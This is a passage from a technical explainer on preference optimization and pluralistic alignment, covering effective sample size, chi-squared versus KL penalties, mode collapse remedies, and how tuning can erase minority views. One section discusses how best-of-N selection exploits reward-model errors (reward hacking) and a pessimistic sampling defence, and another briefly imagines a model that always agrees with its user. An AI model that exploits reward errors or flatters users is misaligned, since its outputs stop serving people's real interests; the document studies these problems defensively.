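| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |

Most of the drop in accuracy came between 1:1 and 2:1, so the minority didn't have to be tiny to be affected. At 10:1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than chance. The minority's win rate also fell below 50%, so preference optimization made the model worse by this group's standards.

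Each win rate came from 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so any single result could be due to chance. But the minority's win rate was lower at 10:1 than at 1:1 for all three pairs of groups. A bigger limitation is that GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the outputs. Real minorities may be less consistent, and their preferences may overlap more with the majority's.

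A test on newer models gives weaker evidence. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and Gemma models to tailor their outputs to different users. They argue that GRPO favours the majority because it scores each answer relative to the average reward in its batch. If the majority's answers typically score 0.8 and the minority's 0.3, a minority answer that scores 0.4 is better than usual for the minority but may still be below the batch average, so training would discourage it.

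Wang and colleagues instead compared each answer with past rewards for the same group of users. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8% in predicting which of four films a user would watch next. Those figures are averages over all users, so they don't show how much minorities gained. The proposed cause is also uncertain, because the paper's formula for GRPO draws each batch of answers for a single user's preferences, in which case other users' rewards wouldn't affect the batch's average reward.

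Neither Chakraborty and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured whether minority-preferred outputs disappeared. To test this directly, researchers could have real raters from each group judge a sample of the reference model's outputs, sort the outputs by which group prefers them, and calculate each set's average reward rank and its retention after tuning. If reward rank determines retention, minority-preferred and majority-preferred outputs with the same reward should have the same retention.

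## Which changes to training or selection keep more diversity?

Some proposed changes make the reweighting gentler, so more of the reference model's outputs keep a reasonable share of their probability. Others shift probability towards good outputs that the reference model seldom gives. That can increase variety while lowering the ESS fraction, as when the pet recommendations went from 90/10 to 50/50.

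### Limiting ESS directly

Because the ESS fraction equals 1/(1 + chi-squared), a developer can protect it by penalizing chi-squared divergence instead of KL:

maximize (average reward under π) − (β/2) · chi-squared

The average reward under π is the reference model's average of w·r, and chi-squared is its average of (w − 1)². The weights must average 1, so we add a multiplier ν for that constraint and set the derivative for each output to zero:

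r − β(w − 1) − ν = 0

Solving for w, and replacing negative values with zero because a probability can't be negative, gives

w = max(0, 1 + (r − ν)/β)

where ν is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give the same solution in slightly different notation.

The weight now rises linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. If β is large, no weight reaches zero and ν is the reference model's average reward. Once β is smaller than the gap between the average reward and the lowest one, the lowest-reward outputs have zero probability. For the four goldfish poems, with rewards 0 to 3 and an average of 1.5, poem A's probability reaches zero when β falls to 1.5.

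| Penalty, with β = 1 | Poem A | Poem B | Poem C | Poem D | Average reward | ESS fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 3.2% | 8.7% | 23.7% | 64.4% | 2.49 | 0.52 |
| Half of chi-squared | 0% | 8.3% | 33.3% | 58.3% | 2.50 | 0.55 |

No distribution with the same average reward has a higher ESS fraction than the chi-squared optimum, but the chi-squared optimum gives zero probability to a poem that the KL penalty would have kept. With normally distributed rewards and an ESS fraction of 0.12, it removes the lowest-reward 79% of the reference model's outputs. It gains 1.78σ in reward, compared with 1.77σ for best-of-16 and 1.45σ for the exponential tilt at the same ESS fraction.

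The penalty guarantees a minimum ESS, which a KL budget can't do. Averaging the formula for w over the tuned distribution shows that chi-squared is at most the gain in average reward divided by β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, chi-squared is at most 10, so the ESS fraction is at least 1/11, or about 9%, whatever the reference model.

### Coverage and reward hacking

Huang and colleagues wanted the penalty for a different reason, to stop selection from exploiting a reward model's mistakes. Their analysis depends on a coverage coefficient. For any distribution π that a developer might hope to match, they define this coefficient as the average of π/π_ref under π, which equals the average of w² under the reference model. If π is the tuned model's distribution, the coefficient is exactly 1 divided by the ESS fraction.

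They prove that targets with a low ESS fraction are hard to reach safely. For any selection method, there are cases in which the true reward falls short of the target's by at least

¼ · √(coverage × reward model's mean squared error)

With an ESS fraction of 1% and a typical reward error of 0.05, the shortfall can be at least 0.125. Best-of-N doesn't generally achieve the best possible guarantee. Even at the best N, its worst-case shortfall scales with ε^(2/3), where ε is the typical reward error, whereas the lower bound scales with ε. Raising N further increases the worst-case shortfall.

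Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples approximately from the chi-squared optimum without any training:

1. Draw N answers from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the constant that makes the average of the weights equal to 1.
3. Go through the answers in order, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

With a well-chosen β, the method's shortfall matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, and drawing more answers doesn't weaken the guarantee. But choosing that β requires knowing both the coverage and the size of the reward errors. The straight-line weights also keep the number of draws small. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, step 3 needs roughly 20 draws per answer, while the same procedure for an exponential tilt could need exp(20), or about 485 million.

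Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism on Phi-3-Mini, using up to 8,192 draws per question. On GSM8K with the weak reward model OASST, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the stronger ARMO-RM, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that right-or-wrong questions suit best-of-N because the ideal distribution for them gives every correct answer the same weight. They measured accuracy and reward but not diversity.

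### Why a different divergence isn't enough

Chi-squared and both directions of KL are f-divergences. Like forward KL, a chi-squared penalty leaves the 100-to-1 ratio of algebra to geometry unchanged, because an output's weight still depends only on its reward.

Xiao and colleagues point out that replacing KL with another f-divergence leaves the reference model's bias in place and adds a further mismatch with raters' preferences. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and raters split 80/20 between them. At β = 1, the KL optimum also splits 80/20, but the chi-squared optimum splits 85/15. At β = 0.5, the KL optimum still gives the minority's answer 6% of the time, while the chi-squared optimum never gives it. A developer who wants to keep answers that a minority prefers would do better with KL here, even though the chi-squared penalty protects ESS.

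According to *SAGE*, removing the KL penalty or changing its strength during training can widen the range of problems a model can solve when given many attempts, but often leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy on the first attempt.

### Matching the raters' proportions

Xiao and colleagues start from the distribution they want and work backwards to the penalty. Their target is

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r) over all outputs)

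Under preference matching, when raters split 80/20 between two answers, the target is to give those answers 80% and 20% of the time, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. Requiring a penalty on an output's own probability π to have this target as its optimum gives a differential equation, whose solution is −ln π plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −ln π is the entropy, so the objective becomes the average reward plus the entropy, with no reference model and no β to tune.

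Even perfect matching can lower the chance that users get the answer they prefer. If a model always gives the majority's answer to a question that splits users 80/20, a randomly chosen user gets the answer they prefer 80% of the time. If the model gives each answer in proportion to the share of users who prefer it, that falls to 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

A worse problem is that almost all possible texts are gibberish. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which makes about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. Even if the reward model scored every meaningless sequence 100 points below the sensible ones, which would divide its probability by exp(100), or about 10⁴³, most of the output would still be gibberish. Training with the pure version broke OPT-1.3B. Its perplexity, which measures how improbable the average token is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF.

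Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, which applies the entropy term only where the reference model's probability exceeds a threshold and the usual KL penalty elsewhere. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, presumably for individual tokens, since hardly any whole response is that probable. Their theorem is about whole responses, so it may not apply to the version they tested.

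The table gives the largest improvement they highlight for each model. Mismatch is the average divergence from the reward model's preferences, measured on pairs of responses.

| Model and method | Mismatch (nats) | Entropy | Perplexity | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard RLHF | 2.23 | 1.05 | 4.82 | 108 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional matching | 1.57 | 0.79 | 5.64 | 254 |
| OPT-1.3B, standard RLHF | 1.16 | 1.85 | 6.81 | 110 |
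| OPT-1.3B, conditional matching | 0.68 | 1.71 | 7.08 | 229 |

The mismatch fell by 29% and 41%, but the entropy also fell, by 25% and 8%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold steers the model towards responses that were already likely. The entropy figures appear to be per token, so the much longer responses may still have more entropy in total.

Length may also explain part of the improvement, because differences in length can push two responses' relative probabilities close to 0 or 1. If most responses are about 250 tokens long, their lengths differ less, so the mismatch could shrink even if the model doesn't represent anyone's preferences better.

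### Separating variety from the reference model

KL divergence can be split into two parts: the cross-entropy, which penalizes outputs that the reference model finds unlikely, minus the entropy of the tuned distribution. Standard training gives both the same strength, β. Slocum and colleagues give them separate strengths in soft preference learning:

maximize (average reward) + α · (entropy of π) − β · (cross-entropy with π_ref)

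The optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α). For two outputs, where a share p of raters prefers y, this gives

π(y)/π(y′) = (π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′))^(β/α) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

Setting α = β recovers the standard formula. At α = 1, the raters' odds enter the formula unchanged, which Slocum and colleagues call proportional representation. The proportionality is approximate because the reference model still has some influence. If raters and the reference model both favour an answer 80/20, then α = 1 and β = 0.1 give 82/18. The result becomes preference matching only when β = 0.

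In this case a higher α also raises ESS. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and raters split 80/20, the ESS fraction is 0.50 at α = β = 0.1 and 0.74 at α = 1.

An ordinary entropy bonus is usually too weak to preserve diversity. Slocum and colleagues note that the bonuses used in reinforcement learning tend to be orders of magnitude smaller than theirs. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites earlier work showing that entropy bonuses alone don't prevent collapse once a model becomes confident in one suboptimal solution. It proposes instead to train the model so that its sampled answers match a distribution derived from their rewards.

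The optimum of soft preference learning is the standard optimum raised to the power β/α and rescaled. This works like a sampling temperature of α/β for whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens the choice of each token separately, so a long response has many chances to go wrong. Flattening whole responses keeps the best one most likely, but it can still make garbled text too likely. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a garbled text that was exp(−100) times as likely as a fluent one under the reference model becomes exp(−10), or 1/22,000, times as likely, ignoring any difference in reward. Since there are far more than 22,000 ways to garble a text, garbled versions can together become more likely than the fluent one.

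Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of quality against three measures of diversity. In all nine plots, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature. In six of them, it beat every sampling method they tried, including ones that cut off unlikely tokens. Quality still fell as α rose, and the best results came from values of α between β and 1.

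The cost is easiest to see in mathematics. The researchers compared DPO with soft preference learning at α/β = 1.1 on GSM8K problems, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct:

| Problems | DPO, 1 attempt | Soft, 1 attempt | DPO, 128 attempts | Soft, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

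The extra variety from soft preference learning helped only on hard problems with many attempts, and DPO was better throughout for a user who wants one answer. At α/β = 1.2, soft preference learning's score on hard problems after 128 attempts dropped to 43.1%, below DPO's. When the researchers also cut off unlikely tokens, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems, while soft preference learning did best on the hard problems from MATH, a more difficult dataset.

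They also asked the models for 32 responses to each of 60 political statements, and had GPT-4o mini rate how strongly each response agreed with the statement. At α/β = 2, the soft model's ratings for a typical statement varied about as much as those for DPO at a token temperature of 1.4, and more than those for ordinary DPO. The soft model's responses were more coherent. One of the high-temperature DPO responses degenerated into word fragments, which GPT-4o mini rated as strong agreement, so some of that model's apparent range of opinion may be due to nonsense.

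### Changing the reward

Another approach leaves the penalty alone and pays more for good outputs that are rare. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues start from the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under the tilt. The two are equally likely when

r(a) + β · ln π_ref(a) = r(b) + β · ln π_ref(b)

MARA picks a good output that is common under the reference model as an anchor, then raises the rewards of rarer good outputs until the optimal policy makes them as likely as the anchor. The new optimum is uniform over the good outputs and stays close to the reference model where there are no good outputs. With β = 0.04, if geometry is 100 times rarer than algebra under the reference model and earns the same reward, it needs a bonus of only 0.04 · ln 100, or 0.18, to become as common.

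In tests on language models, with and without automatic checkers, and on a model that designs molecules, MARA reportedly increased diversity without reducing quality. But making individual outputs equally likely doesn't necessarily make the ideas in them equally likely. If a geometric solution can be worded in ten times as many acceptable ways as an algebraic one, a uniform distribution over acceptable texts uses geometry ten times as often.

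Inverse probability scaling works on outcomes, such as final answers or strategies, instead of individual texts. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu attribute mode collapse to how training updates a model. In a simplified setting, the update for an outcome is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model solves a problem with algebra 20% of the time and with geometry 0.2% of the time, and all its other attempts are wrong. Both strategies have the same advantage, but the update for algebra is 100 times larger. The difference between the updates shrinks as wrong answers disappear, because both advantages approach zero.

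One remedy divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, estimated from its frequency in the batch. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1, and 12 of 16 answers use algebra, 2 use geometry and 2 are wrong. Each algebra answer then receives 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each geometry answer 1/0.125 = 8, so both strategies receive 16 in total. Without a KL penalty, training converges to a model in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward. However, a strategy absent from the batch still receives no reward, and a strategy used in 0.2% of answers is absent from 97% of batches of 16.

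The gains on HypoSpace were large. This benchmark uses reasoning problems with a known, finite set of valid answers, so one can count how many of them a model finds:

| Task | Ordinary GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 10% | 61% |

On one molecule-design task, the method found 1,580 distinct high-scoring molecules, while an established method found 418 with the same number of reward evaluations. But the method's recovery in the causal task ranged from 18% to 44%, depending on the batch size and the minimum probability used in the division. In a small grid test, the model kept both outcomes but used only a few of the routes to each.

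Making probability proportional to reward suits a checker that awards 0 or 1. It suits a Bradley-Terry reward model much less, because adding a constant to all the model's scores changes the target distribution but not the model's predictions. In the goldfish example, rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the best poem 50% of the probability, but adding 10 to each reward reduces that to 28%. When there are many mediocre outcomes, they can also receive most of the probability. If a hundred outcomes score 0.5 and one scores 1, the best gets only 2%.

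### Selecting with several rewards

A developer can also avoid pooling the raters. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies models that retrain repeatedly on their own selected outputs. In each round, the model generates K candidates, and a selection rule picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the candidate's reward. With one reward and a large K, t rounds tilt the output distribution exponentially with β = 1/t, so the distribution collapses as the rounds continue.

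The researchers instead pick one of two reward functions at random each time, the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. They prove that if each group's favourites score poorly with the other group, the shares of the two sets of favourites settle close to q and 1 − q.

Suppose 80% of selections use the majority's reward, and each group gives its own favourites 3 points and the other group's 0. Under the update formula, the majority's favourites settle at an 83% share and the minority's at 17%. If the developer instead averaged the rewards with the same weights, the majority's favourites would score 2.4 and the minority's 0.6. After eight rounds from equal shares, the minority's favourites would be about 1.8 million times rarer than the majority's.

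The guarantee depends on how strongly the groups disagree. If each group's favourites score only 1 point lower with the other group, the guarantee protects a minority only if the minority's reward is used in more than about 37% of selections.

Outputs that are nobody's favourite can vanish. Falahati and colleagues assume that everything outside the two sets of favourites loses probability in every round. In the example above, a compromise that both groups score at 2 does lose probability, but one that both score at 2.5 would gain probability, which violates the assumption. They also assume that retraining reproduces the selected distribution exactly. In their experiment on artificial data with two clusters, two rewards preserved both clusters and a single reward didn't, which agrees with the theory.

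### Comparing the changes

| Change | What it preserves | Main cost | Effect on the ESS fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty | The highest ESS for a given average reward | Deletes the lowest-reward outputs | Raises it, and guarantees a minimum when rewards are bounded |
| Preference matching | The raters' proportions | Less reward on divided questions, and less fluent text | Lowers it where raters like outputs that were rare |
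| Soft preference learning | Something between the standard optimum and the raters' proportions | Lower accuracy on the first attempt | Usually raises it if the reference model was balanced |
| MARA | All good outputs, equally | Little reward, if "good" is well defined | Lowers it where good outputs were rare |
| Inverse probability scaling | Outcomes in proportion to reward | Keeps mediocre outcomes | Lowers it where good outcomes were rare |
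| Several rewards | Each group's favourites | Can remove everything else | At most the favourites' original share |

ESS can fall sharply even when variety increases, as the algebra and geometry example shows. After the standard optimum removes the wrong answers, the model uses algebra 99% of the time. Its ESS fraction is 0.20, and the inverse Simpson index for strategies is 1.02. MARA or inverse probability scaling would make the two strategies equally common, which raises the index to 2. But geometry's share would grow from 0.2% to 50%, which gives geometry answers a weight of 250 and lowers the ESS fraction to 0.008. A developer who chose the method with the higher ESS would therefore pick the standard optimum, which almost never uses geometry.

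A better target also doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. MARA still has the problem that Dymetman identified with a small β. With β = 0.04, dropping half of the good outputs lowers the objective by only 0.028. Under soft preference learning with α = 1, the same omission lowers it by 0.69, or 25 times as much.

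## What does the loss mean for pluralistic alignment?

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that serve people with different values and opinions. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three versions of the aim:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, often within one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
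- **Steerable pluralism:** the model can faithfully adopt a perspective that someone asks for, such as a culture, a political view or an ethical theory.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Of the three kinds of pluralism, only distributional pluralism directly concerns how often each answer appears. It compares the model's distribution of answers with a population's, whereas ESS compares the tuned distribution with the reference model's. A model with a low ESS fraction can therefore succeed or fail at any of the three.

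### Covering the reasonable views

The earlier example of a model that always presents both sides of a question meets the Overton aim, even though its ESS fraction is at most 0.1. A filter that keeps a tenth of the reference model's answers, all arguing for the same side, also has an ESS fraction of 0.1 but does not meet the aim at all. Lake and colleagues describe the change they found in chat models as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism.

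Optimization can also pursue this aim directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give answers that cover several perspectives. Whether ordinary RLHF encourages such answers depends on the raters. Pooling their choices can favour a balanced answer, as in the earlier example about cars, but Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that people like assertive answers, which would work against balance.

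A direct test compares the views in an answer with the views people hold. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend measuring coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of people's views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that people support. If people hold six reasonable views and an answer lists five views, four of which are among those six, coverage is 67% and validity is 80%. A model can raise its coverage by listing every view it can generate, but this lowers its validity.

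Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues exclude questions when evidence settles the answer or nearly everyone accepts it. Without that limit, a model would present settled questions as open.

### Adopting a view on request

Each prompt has its own ESS, and adding an instruction to answer from a particular perspective creates a different prompt. Tuning could make a model always give the majority's answer to the plain prompt without changing its answers to prompts that specify a perspective. The ESS fraction would then be low for the plain prompt and 1 for the others.

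A low ESS fraction on a steered prompt can reflect an improvement. If the reference model adopts the requested view in 20% of its answers and tuning keeps only those answers, the ESS fraction is 0.2, but the tuned model follows the instruction every time.

There is some evidence that post-training does harm steerability. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models struggled to adapt to examples in the prompt. The instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were also worse calibrated than their pretrained versions in all ten comparisons. But post-training doesn't have to harm steerability. The paper's proposed remedy, post-training on many different distributions of answers, usually matched the pretrained models' steerability and sometimes improved on it.

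### Matching a population

For distributional pluralism, a high ESS fraction does guarantee something. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, or the proportion of answers that would have to change to turn one set into the other. Between the tuned and reference distributions, it equals half the reference model's average of |w − 1|. An average of absolute values can't exceed the square root of the average square, so

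distance from the reference model ≤ ½ · √(chi-squared)

With an ESS fraction of 0.9, the total variation distance between the tuned model and the reference model is at most 0.17. If the reference model matched a population exactly, the tuned model's share for any position would be within 17 percentage points of the population's. If the reference model was far from the population, the tuned model can't be much closer. With a low ESS fraction, the tuned model may have moved a long way from the reference model, but the fraction doesn't show whether it moved towards the population or away from it.

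A reference model's answers can be far from those of any population. Sorensen and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions with the answer shares for each country, to measure the Jensen-Shannon distance between models' answers and people's. This distance is 0 for identical distributions. For US answers, it rose from 0.37 before alignment to 0.53 after it for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. Nearly all the other comparisons also showed an increase. The distance between Japanese and American answers is only 0.26, and even before alignment, every model tested was farther from American opinion than Japanese opinion was.

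These models are older, and the comparison covers all of their post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference optimization. Karouzos and colleagues found a heavy loss on PRISM, which suggests that newer models still lose variety on questions about values, though that study didn't compare the variety it measured with a survey.

### Does more diversity mean better representation?

If tuning makes a model's answers too uniform, an obvious remedy is to reward variety. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tested this on a task with known targets. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a description of a distribution, such as a biased coin, and asked it for one random draw. The error is the total variation distance between many draws and the target, minus the distance a perfect sampler would have by chance. The table gives median errors, excluding one family of distributions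 with many rare outcomes.

| Training | Distributions used in training | Same families, new parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.477 | 0.483 |
| Reward for diversity | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| Reward for matching the target | 0.101 | 0.161 |

Rewarding diversity alone made the model worse than no training at all. One coin, which should land heads 0.5% of the time, shows how this can happen. The untrained model gave heads a probability of 67.8%, so a correct model would be far less varied. Training on the target lowered that probability to 4.1%, which corresponds to an ESS fraction of about 0.35 and reduces the inverse Simpson index from 1.8 to 1.1. By both measures the model lost variety, although it became more accurate.

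The successful method gives each answer its own reward:

reward = 2 · (target share − share among the other answers in the batch)

If an answer should appear 10% of the time but makes up 5% of the other answers in the batch, it gets a reward of 0.1. If it makes up 15%, it gets −0.1. A single score for the whole batch would teach the model nothing under GRPO, which subtracts the batch average and so would leave every answer with zero.

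This experiment doesn't show that every diversity reward is harmful. Arabi and colleagues tried only one strength of one entropy bonus on a small model, and they tested it with coins rather than opinions. They also applied the target-matching reward to GlobalOpinionQA, where the error on new questions fell from 0.26 to 0.03, but the prompts stated the survey result, so the model only had to reproduce it. When they removed the stated shares from a mixed set of opinion questions and draws from an urn, training still reduced the error from 0.31 to 0.11. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about two points.

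Adjusting a model's settings doesn't reliably help either. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) reports that models still portray groups, especially minoritized ones, as too uniform after these adjustments.

Developers rarely have a survey for the question at hand, so Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to estimate the population's answers without one. They found that for 56.8% of the question-country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, no answer got more than 60% of responses. On these questions, two existing methods still put too much probability on one answer. One asks the model to answer for a given country, and the other, Modular Pluralism, combines models trained on the writing of different communities. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that Modular Pluralism assumes each of those models represents its community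 well, which is hard to test.

Wu and colleagues instead use public statistics to divide a country into groups by age, gender and other attributes. A language model writes several perspectives for each group and predicts how someone with each perspective would answer, and the method averages these predictions. This reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance from survey results by 8% to 26% compared with Modular Pluralism. Using multiple perspectives without the demographic information generally made the match worse, so variety helped most when it reflected the country's demographic groups. Where a country largely agreed, the predictions correctly stayed concentrated.

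The sampling settings may explain part of the concentration in the older methods. Wu and colleagues estimated answer probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling, so a 60/40 split appears as 98/2. Averaging predictions over many perspectives can restore the spread even if each prediction is just as extreme. But this averaging relies on a language model to predict what, say, an older religious woman thinks, and the researchers warn that it may reproduce stereotypes.

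### Keeping several reward functions

A single pooled reward can misrepresent raters before any optimization begins. Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey of social choice that the scores can depend on how many near-copies of an answer are among the candidates. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each answer beats one rival and loses to the other, both by two to one, so all three get the same reward. If the candidates include many paraphrases of B, A gets the highest reward because it beats B, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

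*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, avoids pooling by keeping a weighted set of reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the weighted share of functions that score the first higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. For example, if 80% of raters prefer one answer, four out of five equally weighted functions could score it higher.

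The developer then tunes a separate model to each function. With a small β, each model nearly always gives the answer its function scores highest. But a system that picks one of the five models at random for each request still gives one answer 80% of the time and the other 20%, whereas a model tuned to a single pooled reward at β = 0.1 gives the more common answer 99.9999% of the time. The same five models can serve the other two aims if the system shows every model's answer or lets the user choose a model.

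The set of reward functions can be small. Suppose we pick k raters at random and use each one's preferences as a reward function. If a share p of all raters prefers an answer, the share among the k has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five functions therefore give a standard error of at most 10 percentage points.

In practice nobody knows any rater's full preferences, so Halpern and colleagues train the reward models one after another, with each new one learning whatever part of the vote shares the existing set gets wrong. On four datasets, two to four reward models predicted vote shares better than any single function that only picks a winner. This is a weak comparison, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a 60/40 vote while a function that only picks a winner must predict 100/0. The benefit of separate functions should appear after optimization, which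 would amplify the 60% majority. The researchers showed that their functions rank outputs differently, but they used best-of-N instead of tuning a model to each one.

Matching how raters split on every pair of answers doesn't guarantee matching their first choices, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. If half the raters rank three answers A-B-C and half C-B-A, every pair splits 50/50 and B is nobody's favourite. If raters are spread evenly over all six possible rankings, every pair also splits 50/50, but B is the favourite of a third of them. No method could use pairwise votes to tell these two populations apart.

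Calibration can also miss rare outputs because it averages over pairs drawn from the reference model. Answers that make up 1% of the model's output appear in only about 2% of pairs, so completely wrong predictions for all those pairs would add about 0.02 to the average squared error.

Halpern and colleagues prove that one can remove functions that represent extreme views with limited loss of calibration. This could also remove the function that represents a real minority. If the same 20% of raters disagree with the other 80% on every pair, the minority's function disagrees with a random rater 80% of the time, and the majority's function 20% of the time. A rule that excluded functions with more than three times the lowest possible disagreement would remove the minority's function.

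### Should answers follow the population's proportions?

The case for proportional answers is clearest when a model stands in for a population. Researchers who use a model to pilot a survey or simulate a community need minority answers at realistic rates, and a model that always gives the majority's answer can't provide those.

Sorensen and colleagues object that RLHF treats disagreement between raters as noise, when on questions of value it is information about what people want. They also cite work showing that unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The same people would lose at every institution if all of them used a model that always sides with the majority.

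Proportional answers are wrong for questions of fact. If 30% of a population believes a false claim about vaccines, a proportional model would assert it in three of every ten answers. Harmful opinions raise a similar problem, because the model would express them as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest first restricting the answers to reasonable ones. If opinions split 60/30/10 and the last is unacceptable, the model would give the other two in a 67/33 split.

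Even on legitimate disagreements, the developer must choose which population the model should reflect, and the choice isn't obvious for a chatbot with users worldwide. Halpern and colleagues don't want a model to mirror the population on highly contested issues, where they say a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They add that frequent refusals make a system less useful and that an apparently neutral answer can still be slanted.

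Proportions across all users are also a poor guide to what any one user sees. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) notes that people in a conversation see one reply at a time, and each reply depends on what they have just said. If 80% of users held one view and 20% the other, a model that always agreed with its user would match the population exactly, but no user would hear an opposing opinion.

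So proportional output suits simulation, and perhaps creative work, better than advice. Someone who asks whether a city should ban cars gains little from an opinion drawn at random from the public. One answer that explains the main positions and how common each is would usually help more.

### What to measure besides ESS

A developer who cares about representation should also measure each position's retention, the model's distance from a population survey, and how well it can be steered. Suppose a survey asks a city's residents about banning cars from the centre, and the developer sorts many answers from each model by position:

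| | Survey | Reference model | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a ban | 50% | 80% | 85% | 55% |
| Against a ban | 30% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| For a ban with exemptions | 20% | 5% | 0% | 15% |
| ESS fraction for the three positions | – | 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Retention of the exemptions position | – | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total variation distance from the survey | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Model X has the higher ESS fraction, but it has dropped a position that a fifth of residents hold. The earlier bound on deleting groups implies that a model can have an ESS fraction of 0.95 and still have lost a position with a 5% share. Model Y moved further from the reference model but ended up much closer to the residents' views.

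For steerability, Wu and Bodhwani compare the model's distance from a group's real answers with and without the instruction:

gain = (distance without steering) − (distance with steering)

Suppose residents of an outer district split 20/60/20 on the same three positions. When prompted to answer as these residents would, model X gives 25/60/15 and model Y gives 50/35/15. Model X's distance from the district falls from 0.65 to 0.05, while model Y's falls only from 0.35 to 0.30. Model X therefore represents the district better on request, although it represents the city badly by default.

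It is important to report results for each group as well as the total. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer an option. A model that reverses the two figures matches the overall 50/50 split but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Retention matters for a similar reason. If people split 70/20/10 and a model answers 70/30/0, the total variation distance is only 0.1, but the view held by one person in ten never appears in the model's answers.

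The shares should come from the model's actual answers, since asking it to state the percentages doesn't measure how it samples. On five of the six families of distributions that Arabi and colleagues tested, the untrained model described at least 90% of the targets correctly but sampled from them badly.

Small samples limit all of these comparisons. With 100 answers, even a perfect sampler would typically be about 0.05 from the city survey by chance, so we couldn't distinguish model Y's distance from a perfect sampler's. Surveys have the same problem. If only 50 respondents live in the outer district, a 20% share has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.
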